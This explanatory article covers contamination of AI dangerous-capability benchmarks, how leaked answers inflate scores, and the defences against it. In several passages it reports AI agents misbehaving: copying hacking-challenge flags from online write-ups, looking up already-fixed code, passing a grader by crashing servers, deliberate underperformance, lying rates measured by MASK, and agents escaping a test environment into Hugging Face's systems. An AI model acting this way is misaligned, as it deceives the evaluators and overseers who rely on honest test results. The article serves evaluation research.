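# Contamination-resistant tests of dangerous AI capabilities, and safety thresholds based on public benchmarks

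## What is being tested, and what is contamination?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would enable severe harm, such as finding exploitable software flaws or troubleshooting hazardous laboratory work. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, which learn from very large collections of text) usually run these tests during training and before release. The results help them decide who may use the model, which requests it should refuse and how tightly to guard it against theft. Many of the tests are public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items that anyone can download, often with the answers. A model may therefore have seen the answers in its training data, so its score can reflect recall as well as capability.

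### From a test score to a safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice at companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes several ways of testing for dangerous capabilities. The simplest is to compare a new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions than a model the developer has already judged safe to release, it probably adds little risk. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can supply a skill that attackers need to cause serious harm but often lack. For example, if experts believe that novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skill, the developer tests whether the model can provide it. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a safe stand-in for much of the attack process, some with the model and some without, and the developer measures the difference.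 Comparisons between models rely mostly on benchmarks, and bottleneck assessments rely on them in part. Simulations need human participants and cost far more.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which capabilities call for which safeguards. The first appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the framework requires new safeguards or further assessment. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set one at the point where a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate-level technical background obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

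The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the arrangement as an "if-then" structure. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, and a further judgement follows on whether the model is safe enough with them to deploy or to train further. The attraction is that a developer doesn't need heavy protections against abilities that no model has yet, but has a definite trigger for adding them once a model gets close.

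Most thresholds describe what a person could do with the model, so someone has to decide which benchmark score corresponds to that description. The Frontier Model Forum counts this among the hardest parts of a bottleneck assessment. Developers compare the model with human experts, look at the results of simulations, or ask specialists for a judgement and add a safety margin. A few frameworks specify a benchmark score in the policy itself.

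Regulators have also started to use thresholds. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to set measurable risk tiers.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Ruling out a capability means arguing from a low score that the model lacks it, and ruling one in means arguing from a high score that the model has it. A benchmark can be good for one argument and poor for the other.

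A test can rule out a danger when the skill it measures is necessary for the harm, because a model without that skill cannot help cause it. To rule a danger in, the skill would have to be close to sufficient. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction for its own test of hazardous knowledge. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to assist an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine that knowledge into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

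Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is an example of testing to rule out danger. Meta wanted to release the weights of its coding model, Code World Model, so that anyone could run and modify it. It ran the same tests on this model and three popular models whose weights were already open. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges, while the others solved 7, 10 and 11. It scored 63.6% on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, while the others scored between 61.4% and 70.5%. From these and similar results, Meta concluded that release was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risk.

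But a model can score low despite having the ability, because it refuses to answer, the prompts are clumsy, or it deliberately underperforms, which evaluators call sandbagging. Evaluators therefore need elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning (further training on selected material) to bring out a model's full ability. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports an unusually thorough attempt. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained one version to comply with unsafe requests and to do better on biology, and trained another on hacking exercises. It judged that neither reached the level its framework calls "High". Meta did no such fine-tuning and acknowledged that a more complete evaluation would include it, so its negative result is weaker evidence than OpenAI's.

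### The benchmarks that recur

Six tests come up repeatedly in frameworks and in developers' reports. Five measure capability. The sixth, MASK, measures propensity, which is what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

**WMDP**, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li and colleagues report that it has 4,157 questions and that guessing would score 25%. The questions deal with precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, because publishing the dangerous knowledge itself would help attackers.

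**The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)** covers practical laboratory work with viruses and uses images as well as text. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, gives reference scores in a draft of its framework of 22.1% for the average expert virologist answering within their own specialty and 35.4% for the best language models of January 2025. The usual reason for saying that a bottleneck still holds is that models perform well below experts, and by early 2025 that was no longer true on this test. These scores don't show that the models could have guided a novice through the laboratory work.

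**ProtocolQA** is part of LAB-Bench, a collection of biology research tasks. Its makers altered published laboratory protocols, and the test-taker must work out how to fix each one so that it gives the desired result. Human experts score 79%. OpenAI also runs a version without answer options. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench, has moved to free responses in more realistic settings.

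**BioLP-bench** also uses altered protocols, but here the model has to find the error. Each protocol contains one mistake that would make the experiment fail, along with some harmless changes. The average expert finds 38.4% of the mistakes. (xAI's draft lists the test as multiple-choice in a table and as open-ended in its text; the text is right.)

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges taken from four professional-level hacking competitions. In each challenge, the contestant breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a secret string, the flag. The fastest human team took 2 minutes to solve the easiest challenge and almost 25 hours to solve the hardest.

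**MASK** measures honesty under pressure. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, first give a model a prompt that creates an incentive to misstate a fact, such as a request for a press statement. They then ask it about the same fact three times without pressure, to establish what it believes. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief. Among leading models of the time, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power knew more of the facts but were, if anything, less honest, which is a good reason to keep propensity and capability separate.

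| Benchmark | Format | Grading | Openly downloadable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Four-choice questions | Program checks the chosen letter | Yes, with answers |
| VCT | Images and text; more than one option can be right | Selected options checked against a key | No: Meta lists it as private |
| ProtocolQA | Multiple choice | Program checks the chosen option | Meta lists LAB-Bench as public, which need not mean every item |
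| BioLP-bench | Open-ended | Language model judges the answer | Meta lists it as public |
| Cybench | Hands-on tasks on a computer | Program matches the flag | Yes, code and data |
| MASK | Pressured and neutral prompts | Language model extracts each claim; program compares them | In part: 1,000 of 1,500 examples |

All six can run with an automatic grader, a program that decides whether an answer is correct without a human judge. The motive is largely practical. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, cite the cost of having subject experts mark the answers. Automatic graders vary widely in reliability. Checking whether a submitted flag matches the correct one requires almost no interpretation, whereas a language model acting as judge makes mistakes. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 MASK examples by hand,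 their labels agreed with the automated result 86.4% of the time.

### Exposure, contamination and inflation

Exposure is the presence of a test item, its answer or a close variant in a model's training data. Contamination is broader and occurs when a model gets information about a test's answers, from training data or elsewhere, other than by using the ability the test measures. Inflation is the part of a score due to contamination.

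Suppose two models take a public quiz of 100 questions on bicycle repair, and each scores 70. Model A saw none of the questions in training and works out 70 of them. Model B can work out only half of such questions, but its training data contained 40 of the 100 with their answers. It recalls those 40 and works out 30 of the remaining 60, for a total of 70. If both models then took a quiz of 100 new questions of the same difficulty, A would score about 70 again and B would drop to about 50.

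B's inflation is therefore 20 points, only half of its exposure, because it would have got about 20 of the 40 leaked questions right anyway. More generally, if a model remembers every leaked answer, and the leaked questions are no easier than the rest, then

score = *e* + (1 − *e*) × *a*, and inflation = *e* × (1 − *a*),

where *e* is the share of questions that leaked and *a* is the share the model can answer by its own ability. For B that gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, with inflation of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The same leak adds more to a weak model's score than to a strong one's. It can thus hide exactly the difference that a capability test exists to find, and nobody who has only the two scores of 70 can tell A from B.

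What counts as contamination depends on what the test measures. WMDP measures knowledge, so a high score is valid if the model learned the answers from the virology literature, but not if it read the WMDP questions with their answer key. Similarly, learning from security manuals does not contaminate Cybench, but reading a solution to one of its challenges does. The protocol tests are harder to classify. They are based on real protocols, so a model that remembers the original text could spot an alteration by comparison, without understanding why the altered experiment would fail. Outside reviewers of OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b made recommendations about its testing, and the changes that followed included a new protocol-debugging test, which the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* describes as uncontaminated. MASK measures honesty, and knowing the true answer does not make a model honest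 about it. A leak would matter if the model learned to recognise MASK's prompts and behaved better on them than elsewhere.

One defence is a held-out test, whose items the makers keep from the public and out of training data. Ren and colleagues hold back 500 MASK examples to check whether models have become fitted to the public ones. Another defence is a fresh task, which its author either wrote after the model's training data was collected or did not release before the test. Freshness depends on the training cutoff, the date after which the developer added nothing to the model's training data. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions for Cybench. Nearly half of its challenges appeared after December 2023, the training cutoff of every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those challenges were fresh for the models with that cutoff, but no Cybench challenge is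 fresh for a model with a cutoff in 2025.

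## How do test answers reach a model?

A model can pick up an answer during training or while it takes the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) divides the training side into four routes, according to what the training data contained: the test item itself, the document that the item's author worked from, news of a later event that settled the answer, or many items built on the same pattern. Acquiring answers during the test is a fifth route. Each route gets past at least one precaution that works against another, so an evaluator can use these distinctions to see which routes their precautions leave open.

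| What leaks | What stops it | What fails to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The item itself, in any wording | Holding the test out; removing its items from training data | Filters that match exact wording, which miss paraphrases |
| The source document | Checking whether sources are public; questions that need several sources combined | Holding the test out |
| The later-known outcome | Questions still unresolved at the training cutoff | Checking the sources, which are older than the outcome |
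| The familiar pattern | Changing names, numbers and details; generating new versions | Writing new items on an old template |
| The answer, acquired during the test | Cutting off the network, cleaning the test environment, reading transcripts | Every precaution that concerns training data |

Only a leak of the item itself counts as exposure. The other four routes can contaminate a test without it.

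### Answers that arrive in training

Test items leak when a benchmark is posted online with its answers and a developer collects that page along with the rest of the web. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) used a search engine and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to look for questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. It found contamination of 1% to 47%, depending on the benchmark, though a leak did not always raise scores. Testing can also leak items. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by running them on closed models through web interfaces.

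A paraphrase or translation of a test counts as the same kind of leak, because keeping the test private would have prevented it. Filters that look for matching strings of words often miss such copies, and models still learn the answers from them. In one experiment cited by Angulo and colleagues, training on rephrased test items raised a fairly small 13-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4.

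A leak of the source document is harder to avoid, because a model may already have trained on the document when someone writes a private test from it. Angulo and colleagues describe an unpublished benchmark in clinical genomics whose questions come from published case reports. A model trained on the reports can recall which gene went with which patient without weighing the evidence. They expect the same problem throughout expert fields such as law and cybersecurity, where the right answer usually has to be public before anyone can write a question about it. Searching the training data for the question's wording won't find this leak. The test's author has to record which documents each question came from, or write questions whose answers no single document contains.

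Training on the source literature does not contaminate a test of knowledge such as WMDP, but it does contaminate the genomics benchmark. That benchmark is meant to measure reasoning from evidence, and a model that has seen the literature can recall the answers instead of working them out.

Some questions ask for a prediction or a discovery, and the answer later becomes public. If a test asks which gene causes a disease, using only the evidence available before the discovery, a model trained after the discovery can recall the answer instead of working it out. Neither a search for copied text nor a check of the sources would detect this, because the question may be new and its sources may all predate the discovery.

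Some cybersecurity tests ask a model to find an unknown flaw in real software. Once someone discloses that flaw, the task becomes exploiting a known one. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark of this kind, which tests models on real phones, databases and networks. Because flaws may be disclosed between runs, Irregular compares models only when they are run at the same time on the same dated version of the benchmark.

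Evaluators can reduce contamination by using questions that were still open at the training cutoff, but outsiders cannot verify the cutoff that a developer reports. Later rounds of training and access to web search can also expose a model to answers published after that date. Angulo and colleagues treat a comparison of dates as evidence, and would let an evaluator record "unknown" where the cutoff is in doubt.

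The familiar pattern is the least clear-cut of the five. The items are new and private, but the model has seen so many like them that it can follow a template. Angulo and colleagues point to mathematical word problems, on which models that score well often fail once a tester renames the people, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Practice on similar problems can also teach real skill, so someone has to decide how much practice the test should reward. Under their procedure, the tester chooses, before scoring, a set of changes that should make no difference to a person with the ability, then reports the score with and without them. A larger drop than chance would explain is evidence that the model depends on the template.

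### Canary strings, filtering and encryption

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's makers put into its files. Model developers can search their training data for the string and discard every document that contains it. The practice dates from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks released in 2022. Many later benchmarks have canary strings that include BIG-bench's, so that developers who already filtered for it would also discard the later benchmarks' files.

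This works only if people who copy the test also copy the string and developers then filter for it. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, found that people had re-uploaded two benchmarks of difficult expert questions, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, without the string. Developers also seem to have let marked documents through. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists several models that can reproduce the BIG-bench string, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Reproducing the string doesn't by itself show that a model saw any answers, because blog posts about AI testing sometimes contain it too. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays a stronger finding, that the base version of GPT-4, before the training that turns a model into an assistant, could recall large parts of the code for four of 19 tasks that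 someone tried.

Google instead removes text that contains benchmark questions, whether or not a canary string is present, according to the post on canary strings and a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini. This catches forum threads that discuss a question and blog posts that reproduce a model's attempt at it. According to the post, however, Google can miss benchmarks that nobody thought to put on its list. The commenter considers Google's method the stronger of the two but would use both. That seems right, since a canary filter can catch benchmarks missing from the list.

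Test makers can publish the answers, or the whole test, in an encrypted form that only people with a key can read. A program that collects web pages for training then picks up scrambled text from which a model can learn nothing useful. Angulo and colleagues pair encryption with a licence that forbids redistributing the material. Gating is a simpler barrier, in which the hosting site releases the files only to users who request access.

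Both measures depend on people not sharing the files openly once they have them. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA were already gated on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, but Han and colleagues found open copies from third parties. Han and colleagues also warn that capable agents may get past simple gating or encryption on their own. An agent that can browse and run code can decrypt the data if the key is on a public page next to it.

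### Answers acquired during the test

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It can find a test's answers with these tools even if they weren't in its training data. In one form of this, which Han and colleagues call search-time contamination, the agent's web search returns material derived from the test, often the question and answer together.

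In one study, three search agents from Perplexity answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The agents retrieved a Hugging Face page with the benchmark's name in its address on about 3.4% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% from SimpleQA and 2% to 4% from GPQA. In one log, the agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a leaked copy of the benchmark and submitted the leaked answer.

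Han and colleagues reran the flagged questions with Hugging Face blocked, because those questions might just have been easier. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. They were a small share of the test, so the effect would change the overall score by about half a percentage point at most. Hugging Face may not have been the only source of leaked answers. The agents also scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA when they could use only pages older than the benchmark, although that restriction removes legitimate new pages as well as leaks. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, so the rates reflect Perplexity's search tool more than agents in general.

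In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined both the addresses and the contents of the retrieved pages. They distinguish results that only point to the benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source passage without the answer, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. Most of their tests ran Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research agent on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older set that many exam-preparation sites have copied, the agent retrieved the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions.

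Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflated an agent's accuracy by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That matches the gap between its accuracy on all 149 (24.8%) and on the 77 where they detected no leak of any kind (20.8%). But the 77 may have been harder, and the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149, which could add at most two percentage points. The 4% is therefore a high estimate. Han and colleagues' comparison is sounder because it uses the same questions with and without the leak.

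For hacking tests, the best evidence comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. CAISI searched its records of past tests for cheating, and Hamin and Edelman report the findings in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how a language model scored each transcript against a list of known ways to cheat on the relevant benchmark. People then checked the successful cases.

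On Cybench, agents searched online for write-ups that competitors or organisers had posted after the original hacking competitions, and some copied the flag from them. CAISI found that GPT-5 succeeded this way three times, o3 once and the other models never. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair past bugs in open-source software, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the code that already contained the repair. An agent can also find an answer without the internet. CAISI discovered that agents came across a Cybench flag accidentally left in a configuration file.

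These cases make up at least 0.3% of the Cybench runs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified runs. The true rates may be higher because the review tool can miss cases. Attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common than successes. The two models that succeeded this way on Cybench were among the newer and more capable models, so the low rates from 2025 are weak evidence that later agents will have low rates.

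Cutting off the internet is the most direct precaution, but it can keep agents from installing software they need. CAISI had left access open on SWE-bench Verified for this reason. Hamin and Edelman recommend stating clear rules in the prompt, closing loopholes and reading transcripts. Angulo and colleagues don't count a prompt as a control, because the test would then depend on the tested model obeying it. A rule still helps where a model might reasonably think it may look things up, but stating the rule doesn't show that the model obeyed it.

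Isolating the test environment can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Accounts differ on whether the agents reached test answers there. Angulo and colleagues report that OpenAI's first disclosure said they had, but that a later independent investigation found they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

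Angulo and colleagues ask evaluators to monitor the isolation boundary from outside, because an agent that can defeat the isolation might also alter its own transcript. They also point out that a benchmark's makers can't certify in advance that a model won't acquire the answers. That risk depends on which model takes the test and with which tools and access, so whoever runs the test has to check each run.

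### Exploiting a faulty grader

An agent that knows nothing about the intended answer can still pass a test undeservedly by getting a faulty automatic grader to accept its work, which Hamin and Edelman call grader gaming. Angulo and colleagues classify a case as contamination if the agent changed what it knows about the answer, and as grader gaming if it changed how the scorer treats an answer already given.

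CVE-Bench shows that an agent can pass a test without having the answer. It asks an agent to exploit a particular known flaw in a server, and the grader checks for an effect such as the server becoming unresponsive. Several models passed tasks without using the flaw, in some cases by overwhelming the server with data. On CAISI's internal version, which includes private tasks, at least 4.8% of runs passed without using the flaw, a far higher rate than CAISI found for contamination on its other benchmarks. Keeping tasks private or cutting off the internet doesn't prevent this, because the agent doesn't need the answer, so the evaluator has to repair the grader.

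Grader faults can also lower a score. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 attempts that graders had marked as failures on tests where agents operate websites and desktop software. They judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of cases the grader had rejected an acceptable result, and in 4.7% the task was broken. They did not review any passes, so they could not estimate how many were undeserved.

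### Does holding a test out close only one route?

Angulo and colleagues' central claim is that a private, held-out test prevents only one of the five kinds of leak, that of the item itself. This is true by definition for the item and its source document, because they distinguish the two by asking whether holding the test out would have prevented the leak. The claim also holds for later-known outcomes and familiar patterns, because keeping a question secret doesn't affect what people learn afterwards or how many similar questions are already in the training data.

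Keeping a test private can help prevent a model from acquiring answers during the test. An agent can't retrieve a copy that nobody has put online, and Wang and colleagues recommend private test sets partly for that reason. Every leaked copy that Han and colleagues detected was on a public site. Angulo and colleagues argue in effect that a held-out test is compromised as soon as it can be reached online, but at that point it is no longer held out. An agent can still acquire answers to a private test in other ways. Keeping the test private would not have removed the flag from CAISI's configuration file, and making a question about an old software bug private doesn't protect the answer if the repaired code is public.

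Holding a test out closes one route, narrows another and does not affect the other three. The closed route, the leak of test items, stays closed only while the test stays private, which is difficult if evaluators must send the questions to a developer's servers. How much each route matters in practice is still unknown. Angulo and colleagues have not yet tried their scheme on documented contamination cases across a broad set of benchmarks.

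### A hacking challenge and an altered protocol

Once solutions to a past competition's capture-the-flag challenge are online, an evaluator can no longer keep the challenge or its answers private. Replacing the flag with a new string would stop a model from passing by submitting a remembered flag, but the model could still find the new flag by repeating remembered steps. A challenge from a competition held after the model's training cutoff avoids both problems, provided the model cannot look up solutions during the test.

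The remaining routes matter less here. The challenge's author may have taken the flaw from a published advisory, but knowing published flaws is part of a hacker's skill. The author fixed the answer in advance, so no later event can reveal it. A model may also rely on familiar patterns. Every model CAISI checked tried at least once to guess a flag from a challenge's wording, but none succeeded. Recognising a common type of flaw is more useful, but that is largely the skill the test is meant to measure.

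A protocol question has a different weak point, which is the published protocol it alters. Even if the altered version stays private, the original can reach a model, much like the case reports behind the genomics benchmark.

How much a model gains from remembering the original protocol depends on the test's format. In ProtocolQA, the model must propose a change that makes the procedure work, so restoring the original step may be enough. BioLP-bench adds harmless changes to each protocol, so a model that compares it with the original finds several differences and must still decide which one would ruin the experiment. Unpublished protocols would be a stronger defence. A model might also learn what kinds of error test writers tend to introduce. Evaluators could check for that by including some unaltered protocols and counting how often the model still reports an error.

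If the agent has web access, it may find the original protocol during the test. Wang and colleagues' results offer limited guidance on how much that would help. On MedMCQA, their agent was right in 62% of the 115 cases where it found the question or its context without the answer, compared with 84% where the search had only pointed to the benchmark. But an original protocol does contain the correct step. Whether looking it up is cheating is also debatable, because CAISI's definition covers only information that would be unavailable in the realistic setting the test imitates, and a novice in a real laboratory could look up a published protocol. Developers should allow the search if they want to know what a novice could achieve with a model and a search engine. To find out whether the model understands the procedure, they should block the search and use a protocol that the model has not read.

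## How much does prior exposure raise a score?

In controlled experiments, the gain from exposure ranges from nothing to more than 50 percentage points. It depends mostly on the size of the model, how often the answers appeared in its training data and how much other training followed. Researchers measure the gain by training two versions of a model on the same data, with test items added for one of them. If that version does better on those items but not on similar items that neither version was trained on, exposure has inflated its score by the difference.

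### Planting test items in the training data

Early experiments of this kind used small models. In one, described in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), contamination produced modest gains in a model with 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. For *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues trained larger models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 325 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They discarded the roughly 10% of translation test sentences that were already in the training text, then inserted 1, 10 or 100 copies of the rest at chosen points in training. They scored the models' translations with BLEU, which measures on a 100-point scale how closely a translation matches a reference translation.

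When the training data contained each test sentence together with its translation, scores rose by up to 30 points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller one. Part of that gain could have been real improvement, because good translations are useful training material. To check, Kocyigit and colleagues also ran the models on the following year's test, which had not leaked. The average gain was up to 26 points larger on the leaked test than on the clean one, so most of the gain was inflation.

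Scores rose most when the leaked data included both the original sentences and their translations. Either one alone produced small and inconsistent gains. The model also needed some knowledge of the language from elsewhere in its training. Leaked translations from Wolof, Yoruba and Acehnese, which were almost absent from the rest of the training data, did not raise scores.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks, inserted some with their answers into the training data up to 144 times, and kept 10,000 others out. They trained the models below on about 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio, which is a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing power.

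| Model size (parameters) | Questions never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

Four copies added 6 points for the smallest model and 16 for the largest. With 144 copies the order reversed, and the smallest model gained 54 points while the largest gained 43. The formula from the bicycle quiz, inflation = *e* × (1 − *a*), explains the reversal. It assumes that a model remembers every leaked answer, which is nearly true after 144 copies, so the weakest model gains most because it has the most room to improve. After four copies a model remembers only some of the answers. Adding *m*, the share of leaked answers it remembers, gives

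inflation = *e* × *m* × (1 − *a*).

The table's last three columns cover only leaked questions, so *e* is 1. After four copies, *m* is about 0.10 for the smallest model and 0.32 for the largest. So larger models memorize more from a few copies, but they also have fewer wrong answers to correct.

### When in training the leak happens

The effect of a leak during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, can wear off. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, 12 copies of the leaked test questions added 18 points to the score of a 124-million-parameter model trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of data. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, they could no longer detect a gain. In another run, they confined the leak to one early stretch of training, and even the effect of 144 copies disappeared after enough further training on new text. When the further training repeated the same 100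 million tokens instead, some of the gain remained.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found that the effect grew with repetition and faded with further training. However, the gain from 144 copies was still statistically significant after the amount of further training that had erased it in Bordt and colleagues' experiment. The paper tentatively attributes some of the gaps it measured to systematic differences between its groups of questions.

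Forgetting also occurs in larger models. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained it on four copies of four benchmarks. Its scores rose by 17 points on average. They then ran 13% of the remaining training, which removed 87% of that gain.

Many recent models train on far more data than the Chinchilla amount, so a few copies early in pretraining may add little. But copies of a public benchmark are usually scattered through the training data, and both studies found that scattered copies raise the final score more than copies concentrated in one period. In one translation test, a leak early in training raised the score by about 70 BLEU points, but the gain shrank to about 40 over the next 100,000 training steps. Evenly spread copies caused no such spike but tended to produce the largest final gain.

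Leaks during fine-tuning are more worrying because little training follows them. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six difficult mathematics and science benchmarks. The model's average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. The gain ranged from 18 points on one mathematics competition to zero on another. A third version, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples, scored 61.2%, so the leak produced part of the score gain that came from a much larger training set.

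The strength of the exposure matters at this stage too. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed versions of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on leaked tests. They measured how much more accurate each model was on the original questions than on paraphrases, then subtracted the same difference for a clean model. The remaining gap was 6 points after one pass through the leaked test and 19 after the standard leak. A higher learning rate, which makes the model change more in response to each example, raised it to 23. Models trained only on the benchmark's legitimate practice questions showed no gap.

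Such leaks happen by accident. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that data for one of the last stages of training Olmo 3 contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test made up of logic puzzles. The researchers could find the copies because Olmo 3's developers publish their training data. The developers have since fixed the error.

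### Training data that only resembles the test

In the 2023 experiment that Angulo and colleagues cite, Yang and colleagues measured the gain on the test items they had reworded. Spiesberger and colleagues asked whether training on reworded items also raises scores on the benchmark's other items.

In one study, researchers divided each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on new items that required the same reasoning as those in one half. On MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 66% to 86–88% on both halves. Training on exact copies of benchmark items had about the same effect. Training on text about similar topics that did not require the same reasoning had almost no effect.

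The other two benchmarks gave different results. On MBPP, which asks for short Python programs, training on similar items added 7 points on the unseen half. It also added 12 points on HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark, so the model had probably improved at coding more generally. On ZebraLogic, similar items didn't help, and one way of rewriting them lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. That result is hard to interpret because the model had already trained on about half the test.

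To estimate a realistic amount of exposure, Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for examples that required the same reasoning as test items in MBPP. They estimated that 4 in every 10,000 training examples matched any given test item in this way. They then fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on data with the same proportion of matching examples for each item in half of MuSR. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models fine-tuned without the matching examples.

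This may overstate the usual effect. Four counterparts is a realistic number for a single item, but every item in half the benchmark had four, so counterparts made up 5% of the training set, which the models went through ten times. For Olmo 3, part of the gap also arose because the clean model's score fell from 57% to 51% between the fifth and tenth passes. The result may also understate the effect, because the search probably missed some similar items and commercial developers often create reworded training data deliberately. The effect will also differ between benchmarks, as ZebraLogic shows.

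### New arithmetic problems for an old benchmark

Planted leaks show the effect of a known exposure, but developers rarely disclose what their models were trained on. Researchers can instead write new items that match a public benchmark in content and difficulty, then measure the fresh-public gap, which is a model's score on the public benchmark minus its score on the new items.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, hired people to write 1,205 new problems similar to those in GSM8K, a popular public set of school arithmetic problems. The new set, called GSM1k, was written without help from a language model. The researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, then compared the difficulty of the two sets. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems.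 When shown one new problem among four old ones, people picked it out 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which are too old to have trained on GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets.

Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the leading models of mid-2024 showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation. But the affected models could still reason. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

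A small gap doesn't prove that a model never saw the test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of inflation, but Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that its developer protected only that model from leaks. They suspect that it could solve the problems without having seen them. The formula also limits the gain from a leak to 5 points for a model that would already answer 95% of questions correctly.

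Later work has also found modest differences among most public models. Xiao and Cheng compared 47 models on original and paraphrased questions from GSM8K and three other benchmarks. The extra advantage on the original wording was zero in the median case and below 3.5 points in 95% of cases. The largest was 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. No model moved more than three places when ranked by paraphrase scores instead. But inflation shared by all models could lift every score past a fixed capability threshold without changing the ranking. The comparison would also fail to detect inflation in a model that had trained on the paraphrases.

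Developers have estimated the effect by checking whether models do better on test items whose text overlaps with the training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports heavy overlap but no gain on SQuAD (reading comprehension) and MATH (competition mathematics). Bordt and colleagues cite estimates from the same paper of gains of up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag, two tests of common sense. *Lost in Inference* (2024) found virtually no inflation for models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. These estimates come from larger models than those in most planted-leak experiments, but they are less reliable, because matching text may contain the question without its answer and the overlapping items may be easier or harder than the rest.

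### Long answers and agent tasks

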